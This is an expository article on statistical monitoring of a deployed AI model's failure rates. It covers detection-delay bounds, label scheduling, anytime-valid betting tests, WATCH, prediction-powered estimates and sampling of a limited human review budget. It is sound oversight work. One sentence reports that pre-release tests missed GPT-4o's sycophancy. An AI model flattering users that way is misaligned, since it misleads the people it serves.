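The first term is the time needed to gather evidence, even if the monitor labels every output after the change. The second is the wait for the next label. If the monitor labels every hundredth output and the change comes just after a label, 99 outputs pass before the next label. The wait would be about half as long for a change at a random moment, but the bound concerns the average delay after the least favourable history.

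Suppose A = 1,000, b = 1% and τ = 1%.

| Failure rate after the change | h | Evidence (log A / h) | Wait (1/b) | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2% | 0.0039 | 1,765 outputs | 100 outputs | 1,865 outputs |
| 20% | 0.43 | 16 outputs | 100 outputs | 116 outputs |

The wait makes up about 5% of the total after the rise to 2%, so checking more often under normal conditions would hardly speed up that alarm. After the rise to 20%, it makes up 86%. Frequent checks are therefore most useful against sudden, large rises in common kinds of failure.

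A limit of A = 1,000 is far too loose for the assistant. The alarms Cao uses average at least A outputs before a false alarm, and the assistant handles 1,000 conversations in less than 15 minutes. One false alarm a year would correspond to A = 36.5 million. This would make the evidence term only about two and a half times larger, because the term depends on the logarithm of A.

The evidence term also assumes very fast reviewers. If the monitor kept labelling 1% of outputs after the rise to 2%, collecting 1,765 labels would take about 176,500 outputs, or nearly two days of the assistant's traffic. The bound holds only as A becomes very large. At A = 1,000, one of the terms it leaves out would cancel most of the evidence term, so the worked figures show how the bound's two terms compare but do not guarantee a minimum delay.

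For severe failures, almost all of the delay in detection comes from collecting enough evidence. Suppose the operator accepts at most 10 severe failures a day and the true number rises to 50. Even with A = 1,000, the evidence term is about 17,000 labelled conversations, or 34 days of the review budget. At a sampling rate of 0.5%, the wait for the next label is only 200 conversations, or about three minutes. Changing the schedule therefore can't shorten the delay much unless reviewers also become better at choosing which conversations to read.

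### Fast alarms need many labels at once

If the harmful change also alters the inputs, the monitor can avoid the wait of 1/b by starting to label as soon as the inputs look unusual. Cao proves that for one simple kind of shift, a signal-triggered monitor achieves a delay of log A / h to first order. If the inputs stay the same, the wait remains whatever the monitor does with them.

Cao tested this with the income classifier described earlier and a second classifier, trained on Californian data to predict commuting times. The second had an error rate of 30.9% in California, and the highest acceptable rate was 34.4%. In one test the data switched to Nebraska, where the inputs differed and the error rate was 43.7%. In another, the inputs stayed Californian, but switching some predictions between right and wrong raised the error rate to 39.4%. These are the average delays with A = 1,000,000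 and a normal labelling rate of 0.5%.

| Monitor | Nebraska | Same inputs, more errors |
|---|---|---|
| Labels every output | 803 | 2,700 |
| Signal-triggered | 847 | 199,500 (no alarm in 493 of 500 runs) |
| Mixed | 848 | 36,400 |
| Reacts to earlier labels | 9,880 | 18,200 |
| Random labels at a constant rate | 143,000 (no alarm in 121 of 500 runs) | 198,500 (no alarm in 485 of 500 runs) |

Runs without an alarm count as 200,000 outputs, the length of the test, so the true averages in those cells are higher.

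The monitor that reacts to earlier labels resembles the control charts with varying intervals. It labels consecutive outputs, raising a score for each error and lowering it for each correct prediction. When the score falls below zero, it stops labelling for 3,057 outputs and then starts again. In normal operation it labels about 15 outputs in a row on average. If errors have become frequent, the score tends to stay above zero, so the monitor keeps labelling. It therefore detected the change much faster than a monitor that labelled outputs at random at a constant rate, even though both labelled about 0.5% of outputs before the change.

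The 0.5% limit applies only before the change, so the comparison needs care. In Nebraska, the constant-rate monitor used at least 700 labels on average before its alarm, spread over 143,000 outputs. The signal-triggered monitor used at most about 850 within 847 outputs. The two needed similar amounts of evidence, but the signal-triggered one collected it sooner. In the running example, 847 conversations pass in 12 minutes but take 85 hours to read, so the operator would need a large team of reviewers on call to detect the change that quickly.

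Monitors that rely on labels alone have delays far above the minimum wait in the formula. When Cao lowered the normal labelling rate from 1% to 0.2% in a simulation with artificial data, the delay of the best such monitor rose from about 4,700 outputs to 20,600, while that of the signal-triggered monitor stayed near 1,300. The best label-only monitor's delay exceeded that of labelling everything by 33 to 39 times 1/b. One label is rarely enough to keep this monitor labelling, so it may pause several times before it detects the change.

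A mixed schedule protects against both kinds of change, with a moderate loss of speed. Cao's version splits the normal labels evenly between the signal-triggered part and the part that reacts to earlier labels. It was as fast as the signal-triggered monitor in Nebraska. When the inputs stayed the same, it took twice as long to raise an alarm as the monitor that used all its labels to react to earlier ones, but it did so in every run.

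Cao's paper is a preprint, and Cao used language models in developing the proofs and programming the experiments. Other statisticians therefore need to check the bound before anyone relies on it. The experiments are easier to judge, though all the real data come from one US census survey.

### When a harmless change uses up the budget

A signal-triggered monitor can label a very large number of outputs when the inputs change, even if the system keeps working well. When the commuting data switched to Alaska, the error rate fell slightly, to 29.0%. But the inputs looked so unusual that both the signal-triggered and the mixed monitor labelled about 99.98% of the next 200,000 outputs, much as the income monitor had done in Washington, DC. For the assistant, labelling that many outputs would use 400 days of the review budget on two days of traffic.

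The monitor behaves this way because it keeps comparing new inputs with the old Californian ones. Cao also tried a version that updates its reference. Once about 3,000 labels show convincingly that the error rate is below the limit, this version treats the new inputs as normal. In DC, with a normal rate of 0.5%, the update reduced the share of outputs labelled after the change from 99.9% to 1.9%. The share fell to 0.4% in the second half of the test, and alarms after harmful changes came exactly as quickly as they did without the update.

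Even so, the harmless change used about 3,800 labels, more than a week of the assistant's budget. Cao tested the remedy only on the income data, and it works only if a few thousand labels are enough to measure the error rate. If the operator wanted to confirm that severe failures had stayed below 10 a day, 3,000 clean labels would be very weak evidence, and the monitor could accept a dangerous shift as normal.

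### Scaling the rate to the change

A drift signal can set the rate of labelling as well as switch it on and off, so that a small change leads to a few extra labels and a large one to many. Azizi, Okui and colleagues (2026), in *Maintaining IoT Device Identification under Concept Drift via Budget-Aware Traffic Labeling*, tested this on a classifier that recognises household devices, such as smart speakers and cameras, from their network traffic. They used the labels to retrain the classifier each week rather than to raise alarms, so the study measures how well a labelling schedule keeps the classifier working.

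The data cover 21 types of device. Azizi and colleagues trained the classifier on traffic from late 2021 and tested it on 3.38 million records of network connections from the next two years. A detector flags a record if any of its measurements, such as packet size, is unusual for the type of device the classifier has named. Each week, the labelling rate is

rate = cap × (records flagged this week / most records flagged in any week so far),

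with a cap of 0.1%. The detector decides only how many records to label. The records themselves are a random sample.

The results are F1 scores averaged over the device types. An F1 score ranges from 0 to 1 and is high only if the classifier identifies most of a device's traffic and rarely labels other traffic as that device's.

| Weekly labelling rate | Records labelled | Average F1 |
|---|---|---|
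| Always at the cap | 0.1% | 0.897 |
| Scaled to the flagged records | 0.083% | 0.893 |
| Chosen at random below the cap | 0.050% | 0.880 |

Scaling the rate saved 17% of the labels with almost no loss of performance, but at about 33,000 records a week, that means labelling 27 records instead of 33. Azizi and colleagues present the scaled schedule's higher score than random rates as evidence for following the detector, but the scaled schedule also used two-thirds more labels. A straight line between the other two results gives a score of about 0.891 for the same number of labels. The scaled schedule scored 0.002 higher, which is less than the variation between repeated runs. The study does not include the natural comparison, a constant rate of 0.083%.

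The formula has two weaknesses for long-term monitoring. One week with unusually many flagged records lowers the rate in all later weeks, because every later count is divided by that maximum. The rate also falls to zero if the detector flags nothing, so changes that the detector misses would get no labels. Using the maximum from only the last few months would reduce the first problem, and a minimum rate would solve the second.

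The classifier's confidence worked equally well as a signal. When Azizi and colleagues set the rate by the number of predictions with less than 80% confidence, the score was 0.894 with 0.087% of records labelled. An operator who already records confidence may therefore not need a separate detector to set the rate.

### After a known change

The schedules so far rely on data to detect changes, but operators already know when they install a new model version, rewrite the assistant's instructions or connect it to a new tool. These changes also break MLDemon's assumption that accuracy drifts by at most Δ per input, because they can make it jump suddenly. Labels from before the change describe the old system, so the operator needs a new estimate quickly.

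An operator can work out a planned increase in checking in advance. Suppose the operator wants to know whether a new version has doubled the rate of factual errors from 0.5% to 1%. Among 2,000 random conversations, reviewers would find 10 errors on average at the old rate and 20 at the doubled rate. If the operator investigates whenever reviewers find 16 or more, the chance of a needless investigation is about 5%, and the chance of catching a doubling is about 84%.

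This check requires 2,000 labeled conversations, which takes four days at 500 labels a day. A doubling of factual errors adds 500 a day, so finishing the check in one day would expose users to 500 additional errors instead of 2,000. If only a tenth of users get the new version that day, the number falls to 50. The new version will still have handled 10,000 conversations, enough for reviewers to label 2,000.

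The increase does not require more labels per month. With one release every 30 days, the operator has 15,000 labels per release. If it uses 2,000 on the first day, about 450 a day remain for the rest of the month. Finding enough reviewers is harder, since 2,000 reviews take 200 hours, or a day's work for 25 people. With half as many reviewers, the check takes two days.

Severe failures are again mostly too rare for the sample to catch. If the new version produced 50 a day instead of 5, a sample of 2,000 would still contain none 37% of the time. But finding even one would be a strong reason to look further, because the chance of finding any at the old rate is only about 10%. The reviewers must also look for the right kind of failure. The tests of GPT-4o missed its sycophancy because they didn't cover it.

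A supplier may replace the model behind the assistant without telling the operator, or a website that the assistant searches may start to publish false information. The operator therefore still needs a random floor, a part of the budget always reserved for outputs chosen at random rather than because of a signal. A floor of 250 labels a day leaves half the monthly budget for special checks. That is enough for three checks of 2,000 labels, perhaps one after a release and two when a drift signal fires. Limiting each check to 2,000 labels also prevents a harmless shift from using up the whole budget. However, the daily checks then take twice as long to collect evidence about any change that neither a signal nor a release announcement reveals.

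## Controlling false alarms under repeated checks

Each additional check adds another chance of a false alarm. An ordinary statistical test at the 5% level raises a false alarm at most 5% of the time, but that limit applies to a single test. Suppose an operator tests fresh data every week while the failure rate stays exactly at the highest acceptable level. The chance of at least one false alarm in a year is then 1 − 0.95⁵², or 93%. On average, weekly tests would produce between two and three false alarms a year, and daily tests about 18.

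*Monitoring a deployed system for drift*, a tutorial for the Python library glide, simulates an assistant that invents facts in a constant 28% of its conversations, below the limit of 30%. Each week, the operator has automated verdicts on 100 conversations and human labels for 20 of them. A separate test each week raises false alarms in weeks 11, 16, 21 and 50.

The operator could compensate by making each test stricter. With 52 tests at a level of about 0.1% each, the chance of a false alarm during the year is at most 5%. But this requires the operator to fix the number of tests in advance, which is impossible if the results determine how often to check.

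### Why a second look makes it worse

Operators naturally check more when a result worries them, which can raise the false-alarm rate. Suppose the operator of the assistant from the running example tests whether more than 5% of its answers are unhelpful. The operator raises an alarm at 34 or more unhelpful answers in 500 random conversations, which happens by chance on about one day in 20. Suppose also that after a count of 30 to 33, the operator has reviewers label another 500 and raises an alarm if the combined count reaches 62. A single test of 1,000 conversations with that threshold would also have a false-alarm rate of about 5%. The two steps together have a rate of about 7%, because the operator takes the second sample only when the first count is already high by chance.

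Each additional check raises the chance of a false alarm. If the failure rate is at the limit and the operator repeats an ordinary test on all the data so far after each new batch, a false alarm is eventually certain.

### A test that works like a bet

An anytime-valid test is a statistical test whose false-alarm guarantee holds however often the operator checks the data. Podkopaev and Ramdas argued for monitors with this property in *Tracking the risk of a deployed model and detecting harmful distribution shifts* (2021). They also wanted the monitors to raise alarms only for harmful shifts.

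One such test, which Cao uses, works like a bet against the claim that the failure rate is at most τ. The operator starts with an imaginary stake of 1. Each review multiplies the stake by

1 + λ(L − τ),

where L is 1 if the reviewer finds a failure and 0 otherwise, and λ sets the size of the bet. The operator raises an alarm when the stake reaches 1/α, where α is the highest acceptable chance of ever raising a false alarm. The value of λ must be below 1/τ so that the stake always stays positive.

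With τ = 1%, λ = 5 and α = 5%, each failure multiplies the stake by 5.95, each success multiplies it by 0.95, and the alarm sounds at 20. Starting from a stake of 1, two failures alone raise it to 35.4, and it stays above 20 if there are also at most 11 successes. Three failures are enough with at most 45 successes. The operator can check after every review and stop as soon as the stake reaches 20.

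The guarantee holds because the stake cannot grow on average while the system is acceptable. If the true failure rate is p, the average multiplier is 1 + λ(p − τ), which is at most 1 when p is at most τ, whatever the earlier reviews found. If the stake has a chance q of ever reaching 20, a bettor who stops there finishes with at least 20q on average. That average cannot exceed the starting stake of 1, so q is at most 1 in 20. Statisticians call this result Ville's inequality.

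### Choosing the bet and restarting it

λ does not affect the false-alarm guarantee, but it strongly affects how quickly the test detects a real problem. Under Cao's formula, λ works best at a failure rate of τ + λτ(1 − τ), which is about 6% for λ = 5 and 2% for λ = 1. The approximate numbers of reviews needed for an alarm, starting from a stake of 1, are below.

| True failure rate | λ = 1 | λ = 5 |
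|---|---|---|
| 2% | 770 | The stake typically shrinks |
| 6% | 95 | 50 |

The figures are somewhat low because the last failure usually carries the stake past 20. With λ = 5 and a failure rate of 2%, the losses from successes outweigh the gains from failures, so an alarm would happen only by luck. An operator who does not know what failure rate to expect can divide the stake among several values of λ and track the total, which preserves the false-alarm guarantee. Cao's monitors combine eight bets.

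A long quiet period causes a different problem by delaying detection. Suppose the operator uses the settings above to test for factual errors, which normally occur in 0.5% of conversations. After 30 days at 500 reviews a day, the stake will have shrunk to almost nothing. If the error rate then jumped to 6%, the stake would take about 10,800 reviews, or 22 days, to reach 20.

The usual remedy, which engineers call a CUSUM procedure, is to reset the stake to 1 whenever it falls below 1. Repeated restarts will eventually produce a false alarm, so the guarantee has to cover a limited period. If the alarm sounds when the stake reaches A, the chance of a false alarm in the first m reviews is at most m/A, the same limit as in Cao's delay bound. At 500 reviews a day, a year has 182,500 reviews, so limiting the chance of a false alarm that year to 5% requires A = 3.65 million. Even with that much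 higher threshold, the test would detect the jump to 6% after about 260 reviews, or roughly half a day.

Betting does not solve the shortage of severe failures. In the earlier example, where severe failures rise to 50 a day against a limit of 10, the stake takes 15 days of reviews to grow from 1 to 20 even with the best λ.

### When the operator may change the sampling rate

Only reviewed outputs can change the stake. If the system is acceptable, each new review multiplies the stake by at most 1 on average, whatever earlier reviews found, so extra reviews cannot make it grow on average. The operator can therefore review 500 conversations one day and 2,000 the next without weakening the guarantee, even if the first day's results prompted the increase.

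This holds only if the operator decides whether to review an output before seeing anything about it. The decision can depend on earlier labels and inputs. The operator can therefore safely review 2,000 random conversations tomorrow because today's look unusual, but can't safely review more of today's unusual conversations, since they may fail more often than average. Cao's monitor follows this rule by letting the inputs in one block of traffic affect labelling only in a later block.

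Betting on conversations that an automated judge has flagged violates the condition. If a tenth of the flagged conversations are failures, each review multiplies the stake by 1.45 on average, and the alarm will typically sound after about two dozen reviews, even if the overall failure rate is well below 1%. Reviewers can still read flagged conversations, but the operator should keep the resulting labels out of the bet or correct for how likely each conversation was to be selected.

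### WATCH

The bet on failures uses only whether each output failed. A model that predicts a number can also become worse by making larger errors. *WATCH* (Prinster, Han and colleagues, 2025) introduces a monitor that bets on the size of the errors. It is meant to adapt to mild changes in the inputs and raise an alarm when the relation between inputs and correct answers changes.

1. The operator keeps a calibration set, a collection of examples with known correct answers from a period when the model worked well. Each example gets a score, such as the distance between the model's prediction and the correct answer.
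2. When the correct answer to a new example arrives, the monitor calculates the share of scores, including the new one, that are larger than the new score, with random tie-breaking. This share is called a conformal p-value. If nothing has changed, p-values are spread evenly between 0 and 1. If errors have grown, small values become more common.
3. The monitor bets on each p-value before seeing it. A bet on small values multiplies the stake by 1.5 − p, so a p-value of 0.05 turns 1 into 1.45. A bet on large values multiplies it by 0.5 + p. The monitor divides its stake between these bets and not betting, based on earlier p-values.
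4. An alarm sounds when the stake has grown by a factor of c. If the p-values are independent and evenly spread, the chance of this ever happening is at most 1/c.

With only these steps, the monitor would also react to harmless changes in the inputs. Suppose a hospital's share of patients under 30 rises from 20% to 40%, and the model predicts outcomes unusually well for this group. Scores would fall, and the bet on large p-values would win even though nothing is wrong.

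WATCH therefore weights the calibration examples to match the new inputs. Each example from a patient under 30 would get a weight of 2, and every other example 0.75. The p-value becomes a weighted share, which stays evenly spread if only the mix of patients has changed. In practice, WATCH estimates the weights with a classifier trained to distinguish old inputs from new ones. These weights correct for input shift and are unrelated to severity weights.

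A second monitor tracks only the inputs, and the weighting starts when it detects a change. Comparing the two monitors can also indicate a cause. If only the input monitor reacts, WATCH has adapted to a mild shift. If both react, the inputs have changed too much for the weights to correct. If only the main monitor reacts, the likely cause is concept drift. This diagnosis becomes unreliable when the inputs and the correct answers change at the same time, because both monitors may react and hide the concept drift.

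Prinster and colleagues tested the adaptation on records from a US survey of medical spending, using a model that gave a range meant to contain the correct value 90% of the time. After 500 of the 3,000 test records, they changed the mix of people, but the ranges still contained the correct value at least 90% of the time. Averaged over 200 runs, the unweighted version raised an unnecessary alarm, while WATCH narrowed its ranges and raised none. In a test on photographs, averaged over five runs, WATCH raised an alarm for severe changes in brightness but not for mild or moderate ones. The unweighted version raised an alarm even for the mild change.

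They also measured how quickly the monitors detected concept drift. The table gives the average number of examples between the change and the alarm. The comparison methods, from Podkopaev and Ramdas, track how often the correct value falls outside the range. Without restarts, the chance of ever raising a false alarm was at most 1%. With restarts, the monitors were set to run for 20,000 examples on average before a false alarm.

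| Dataset | WATCH, no restarts | Comparison, no restarts | WATCH, restarts | Comparison, restarts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Medical spending | 116 | 537 | 102 | 111 |
| Bicycle rentals | 190 | 603 | 156 | 154 |
| Superconductors | 173 | 803 | 143 | 193 |

WATCH was more than three times as fast without restarts, but with restarts it had a clear advantage on only one dataset. The weights did not make it faster, since the unweighted version took 115, 192 and 170 examples without restarts. WATCH also tests a broader claim than the comparison methods, so it can raise an alarm after any change in the errors that the weights don't explain, including an improvement. The operator still has to find out whether the model has become worse.

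The false-alarm guarantee is weaker in practice than in theory. Once the weighting starts, WATCH compares every new example with the same calibration set, so the p-values are no longer independent. Prinster and colleagues explain that the guarantee then requires a calibration set large enough to match the true distribution of scores, or a fresh set for every new example. The estimated weights must also be accurate. In one simulation, a simple classifier could not distinguish old inputs from new ones, and WATCH raised an alarm after a harmless shift.

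In 2026, Prinster and colleagues corrected WATCH's main theorem, which had originally covered any kind of shift. In their counterexample, which has three observations, a bettor can gain 8.3% on average from a bet even though the tested claim is true. The theorem now requires each new observation to depend only on which values came before, not on their order. The input shifts that WATCH is designed for meet this condition, so the experiments remain valid.

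WATCH needs a correct answer for every example it bets on, which for the assistant would again mean human labels. Prinster and colleagues leave monitoring of large general-purpose models and AI agents to future work.

### Adding automated verdicts to human ones

An operator with 500 labels a day may also have an automated judge's verdicts on all 100,000 conversations. Zhang, Cai and colleagues (2026), in *Prediction-Powered Risk Monitoring of Deployed Models for Detecting Harmful Distribution Shifts*, use both in an anytime-valid monitor. For each batch of outputs, they estimate the failure rate as

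estimate = H + η(J − K).

H is the failure rate that people find in the labelled outputs. J is the failure rate that the judge finds in the unlabelled outputs, and K is the rate it finds in the labelled ones. The number η sets how much the estimate relies on the judge.

Suppose reviewers find failures in 5.4% of the labelled conversations. The judge reports failures in 9% of those and in 8% of the rest. With η = 1, the estimate is 5.4% + 8% − 9% = 4.4%. The labelled sample happened to contain a larger share of suspicious conversations than the rest of the traffic, so the formula lowers the estimate.

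If the labelled and unlabelled outputs are both random samples of the same traffic, J and K are equal on average, so the estimate is right on average however bad the judge is. This holds even if a supplier replaces the judge between batches, because a stricter judge raises J and K equally. The operator must use the same judge for both parts of a batch and choose η from earlier batches only. Zhang and colleagues calculate η from the last 60 batches, so that the estimate relies less on a judge whose verdicts match the human ones poorly.

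A good judge makes the estimate more precise. If its verdicts have a correlation of 0.7 with the human ones and there are many more unlabelled outputs than labelled ones, the best η roughly halves the variance. The 500 labels then give about the same precision as 980 labels would without the judge.

The monitor averages the estimates from all batches since deployment and subtracts a margin for chance. The margin is wider when the estimates fluctuate more, and Zhang and colleagues calculate it so that the resulting lower bound is very likely to stay below the true average throughout monitoring. The monitor raises an alarm when this lower bound exceeds the failure rate before deployment (also with a margin for chance) plus a tolerance. This method limits the chance of ever raising a false alarm to a level set in advance, without assuming anything about the judge's accuracy.

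### How much the automated verdicts help

Zhang and colleagues compared this monitor, which received one human label and 15 automated verdicts per step, with one that received only the human label. They set the permitted chance of a false alarm at 25%, which is high for an operator who has to act on every alarm.

In one experiment, a small language model answered exam and general-knowledge questions. Harder questions began at step 200, and the true average failure rate exceeded the limit at step 280. With automated verdicts, the monitor raised its alarm at about step 500, compared with step 530 with labels alone. When η was adjusted to the judge, better judges led to earlier alarms, on average at step 509 with the weakest judge and step 450 with the strongest, GPT-4.1. In a separate check on these questions, the false-alarm rate stayed below its 15% target throughout.

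In another experiment, an image classifier received increasingly noisy photographs. The average failure rate exceeded the limit at step 600. The new monitor raised an alarm at about step 760 and the label-only monitor at about 800. A monitor that used no labels after deployment raised no alarm during the test. When Zhang and colleagues replaced the separate judge with the classifier's own confidence, the alarm came at step 760 instead of 790.

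Automated verdicts saved between 30 and 80 human labels per alarm, a useful but modest reduction. The reduction is modest partly because the estimate subtracts one judge term from another, so it can fall below 0% or rise above 100%, and this wider range requires a wider margin. If the judge is poor and η does not adjust to it, the monitor can be slower than one that uses labels alone. The full guarantee requires labels in every batch. Zhang and colleagues' extension to batches without labels depends on an additional assumption about how automated scores relate to real failures.

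Averaging over all batches is a bigger problem for long-running systems. Suppose the assistant makes factual errors in 0.5% of conversations for 300 days, and the limit is 0.75%. If the rate then doubles to 1%, the average since deployment will take another 300 days to reach the limit, even with perfect measurements.

The delay appears in glide's second simulation, which uses Zhang and colleagues' method. The rate of invented facts began to climb from 28% after week 15 and passed the 30% limit in week 18, but the monitor didn't raise an alarm until week 38, when the true rate was about 55%. In the earlier simulation, it raised no false alarms in 50 stable weeks. However, each result comes from a single run, and the settings allowed a 30% chance of a false alarm. An operator can shorten such delays by starting a new average every month and allotting each month a twelfth of the year's permitted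 false-alarm chance.

The automated verdicts add almost nothing to the estimate for severe failures. Suppose a good judge detects 90% of the assistant's severe failures and wrongly flags 1% of all other conversations. It would flag about 1,000 conversations a day, of which only four or five contain severe failures. Its verdicts would have a correlation of 0.06 with the human verdicts and reduce the variance of the estimate by only 0.4%. They are far more useful for choosing which conversations people should read.

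## Dividing a limited review budget

Suppose the assistant's operator has an automated judge check all 100,000 of the day's conversations for dangerous advice. It flags 1,000 of them, including four of the five severe failures. Reviewers can still read only 500, so the operator gives them 400 random flagged conversations and 100 random unflagged ones.

| Group | Conversations | Reviewed | Chance of review | Severe failures | Found per day, on average |
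|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Flagged | 1,000 | 400 | 40% | 4 | 1.6 |
| Not flagged | 99,000 | 100 | 0.1% | 1 | 0.001 |

Uniform review found 0.025 severe failures a day. With the same 500 labels, reviewers now find 64 times as many, and the average wait for a finding drops from 40 days to less than one. This improvement is possible even though 996 of the judge's 1,000 flags are wrong, because severe failures are 80 times as common among flagged conversations as in all traffic.

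The failure that the judge misses remains very hard to find. Reviewers read one in 990 of the unflagged conversations, so they come across a missed failure about once every 990 days.

In stratified sampling, the operator divides the outputs into groups, called strata, and samples each group at its own rate. In importance sampling, each output has its own chance of review, which might rise with the judge's score.

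### Correcting for the choice of conversations

The operator can't read a failure rate directly off these findings. Reviewers find severe failures in 0.32% of the conversations they read, while the true rate is 0.005%. To correct for this, the operator counts each failure as 1/π failures, where π is the chance that reviewers would read that conversation:

estimated number of failures = sum of 1/π over the failures found.

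Each failure found in review counts as 2.5 if it was flagged and 990 if it was not. On average, the flagged group contributes 1.6 × 2.5 = 4 and the unflagged group 1/990 × 990 = 1, which gives the correct total of 5. This method, the Horvitz–Thompson estimator, is correct on average for any judge. It requires that every output has some chance of review and that the operator knows that chance, which is not possible when reviewers pick whatever looks interesting.

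The estimate is right on average but unreliable on any single day. On 989 days out of 990, it averages 4, which is one too low. On the remaining day, a single conversation raises it to about 994.

If reviewers choose each conversation independently, the variance of the estimate is the sum of (1/π − 1) over all failures, found or not. Under uniform review, each of the five severe failures contributes 199, for a total of 995. Under the 400/100 split, the four flagged failures contribute 1.5 each and the missed one contributes 989, so the total is again 995. Reviewers find 64 times as many severe failures with the split as with uniform review, but they estimate the number of severe failures no more precisely.

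It therefore makes sense to report the two groups separately. After 30 days, the operator knows that the flagged group contains about 4 severe failures a day, give or take one. For the unflagged group, the operator will usually have only an upper bound. By the rule of three, 3,000 clean reviews put the rate below 0.1%, which means fewer than 99 missed failures a day.

### Finding failures or measuring them

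To find as many severe failures as possible, reviewers should read only flagged conversations. If the operator instead wants the most precise estimate of the total number of severe failures, and these are rare, the chance of review in each group should be proportional to the square root of its failure rate. Severe failures are about 400 times as common among flagged conversations as among the others, so a flagged conversation should be about 20 times as likely to be reviewed. Reviewers would then read 84 flagged and 416 unflagged conversations a day.

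| Flagged / unflagged reviews | Severe failures found per day | Variance of the estimated total |
|---|---|---|
| 5 / 495 (like uniform review) | 0.025 | 995 |
| 84 / 416 | 0.34 | 281 |
| 400 / 100 | 1.6 | 995 |
| 500 / 0 | 2.0 | No valid estimate |

After a month of reviews, even the most precise split has a margin of error of six failures a day, when the true number is five. An operator who wants to find dangerous answers and fix their causes therefore loses little by choosing 400/100. But that split makes common failures harder to track, because the estimated rate of unhelpful answers then depends mostly on 100 unflagged conversations. The daily margin of error for that rate grows from two percentage points to more than four.

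### Stratified importance sampling

*Label-Efficient Monitoring of Classification Models via Stratified Importance Sampling* (Marsigli and Lopez de Haro, 2026) combines the two designs for operators who must choose a whole batch of outputs to label at once. The method has four steps.

1. The operator divides the batch into strata using something simple, such as the predicted answer or the customer's age.
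2. Each stratum gets a share of the labels equal to its share of the outputs.
3. Within a stratum, the chance of selecting an output is proportional to sᵅ. Here s is a score that should be higher for likely errors, such as the classifier's uncertainty, and α sets how strongly the selection follows it. With α = 0.25, an output with 16 times the score is twice as likely to be selected.
4. The operator corrects each stratum's error rate for the unequal chances, then averages the strata by size.

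Each stratum of the traffic keeps its share of the labels even if the score is poor. Within each stratum, the score concentrates the labels on likely errors.

Marsigli and Lopez de Haro tested the method on six datasets with known correct answers, repeating each simulation 250 to 1,000 times. They measured efficiency relative to random sampling, so an efficiency of 9 means the estimate is about as precise as one from labeling nine times as many randomly chosen items.

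| Dataset | Error rate | Labels | Stratified | Importance | Combined |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Handwritten digits (MNIST) | 0.99% | 100 | 0.95 | 7.84 | 8.97 |
| Proprietary data | 0.44% | 500 | 2.57 | 4.18 | 6.32 |
| Proprietary data | 0.44% | 2,500 | 2.43 | 4.86 | 4.53 |
| Breast cancer | 2.46% | 50 | 1.24 | 0.92 | 1.65 |
| Credit default | 18.88% | 500 | 1.11 | 1.02 | 1.42 |
| Small photographs (CIFAR10) | 18.83% | 750 | 1.21 | 1.62 | 1.59 |

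On the sixth dataset, a smaller set of handwritten digits, the combined method did slightly better than importance sampling when both used 40 labels (2.52 against 2.28) but worse when they used 80 (2.20 against 3.44).

The savings in labels fall from large to modest as errors become more common. On MNIST, 100 well-chosen labels were as informative as about 900 random ones. Most of that gain came from the score, and the combined method's lead over importance sampling there could be due to chance. The combined method's clearest benefit is protection against a misleading score. On the breast cancer data, such a score made importance sampling slightly worse than random sampling, but the combined method still did better than random sampling.

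An operator should expect somewhat less than these figures suggest. They come from selected combinations of strata and α that differ between datasets, and an operator has to choose a combination without knowing the errors. The lowest error rate in the tests is also nearly 90 times the assistant's rate of severe failures.

The choice of strata also affects the variance. If the operator used "flagged" and "not flagged" as strata, flagged conversations would get only 1% of the labels, or five a day. With random selection inside each stratum, the variance would be 995, about 3.5 times that of the 84/416 split. Marsigli and Lopez de Haro give a formula for when their method outperforms importance sampling, but it holds only if importance sampling would also give each stratum its proportional share of labels. For the assistant, it would be better to stratify by topic and use the judge's verdict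 as the score.

Other methods update the selection as labels come in. On MNIST, an adaptive version of importance sampling reached an efficiency of 10.3 with 100 labels, against 9.0 for the combined method, and 12.8 with 1,400 labels, against 9.3. On the breast cancer data, with only 50 labels to learn from, its efficiency was 1.22, below the combined method's 1.65. Adaptive methods also need the labels to arrive in several rounds, which may not suit an operator who sends out one batch a week.

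### Following a failure to its source

Existing labels can also help reviewers choose which outputs to label next. If reviewers find a wrong answer about a drug, similar conversations are a good place to look for more. *An Adaptive Sampling Framework for Detecting Localized Concept Drift under Label Scarcity* (Pyeon, Cacciarelli and Paynabar, 2025) applies this idea to models that predict a number. Its monitor, PASS, is designed to detect drift that affects only a small region of the inputs. PASS has a fixed number of labels per step and divides them into two parts.

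The exploitation part of PASS requests labels near earlier errors. It picks a labeled example with probability proportional to the square of the model's error on it, then requests a label for a new input close by. An example with three times the error is nine times as likely to be picked.

The exploration part of PASS covers neglected areas. PASS divides the input space into cells and proposes one at random. It is more likely to accept a cell the longer it has been since the last label there.

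An alarm sounds when a smoothed measure of the errors exceeds a limit. Pyeon and colleagues tried both the average of the largest errors in each step and the spread of all errors as the measure, and the two worked about equally well.

The tests of PASS used four artificial functions with two to eight inputs. At a set time, the correct answers shifted in a region covering 1% to 3% of the input space. Each step had 20 labels, and the alarm limits were set so that false alarms came 200 steps apart on average. With half the labels used for exploration and a sudden shift in 1% of the space, PASS raised the alarm 38.6% sooner on average than random sampling. Adding PASS's way of choosing labels to an older monitor halved that monitor's delays, so the gain seems to come mainly from the choice of labels.

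The average delays below, in steps, are for a region of 1%. The shift is in multiples of the ordinary noise in the data.

| Shift | Number of inputs | 20% exploration | 50% exploration | 80% exploration |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2 | 120 | 147 | 128 |
| 1 | 8 | 110 | 124 | 180 |
| 2 | 2 | 41 | 47 | 64 |
| 2 | 8 | 43 | 44 | 71 |
| 3 | 2 | 18 | 21 | 25 |
| 3 | 8 | 19 | 21 | 29 |

PASS is of little use for the smallest shift because its detection delays are not far below the 200 steps between false alarms. It detected larger shifts quickly once exploration had found the region.

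PASS can request a label for any input, which suits a simulation or an industrial experiment. The assistant's operator can only choose among conversations that took place, and would have to look for the ones most similar to a known failure. Exploitation may also keep returning to hard inputs where the model's errors have always been large, even though nothing there has changed.

Pyeon and colleagues prove that exploration never permanently stops visiting any cell, but this guarantee is weak when there are many inputs. Their eight-input test has 65,536 cells, so at ten exploration labels per step, visiting each cell once would take more than 6,500 steps.

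### When a search confirms itself

Looking for failures where they turned up before can create a feedback loop, a risk that researchers have studied in policing. *Runaway Feedback Loops in Predictive Policing* (Ensign, Friedler and colleagues, 2017) models a town with two areas and one officer. Each day the officer goes to one area, with a probability equal to its share of recorded crimes. If the officer sees a crime there, it is added to the record, which makes a return to that area more likely.

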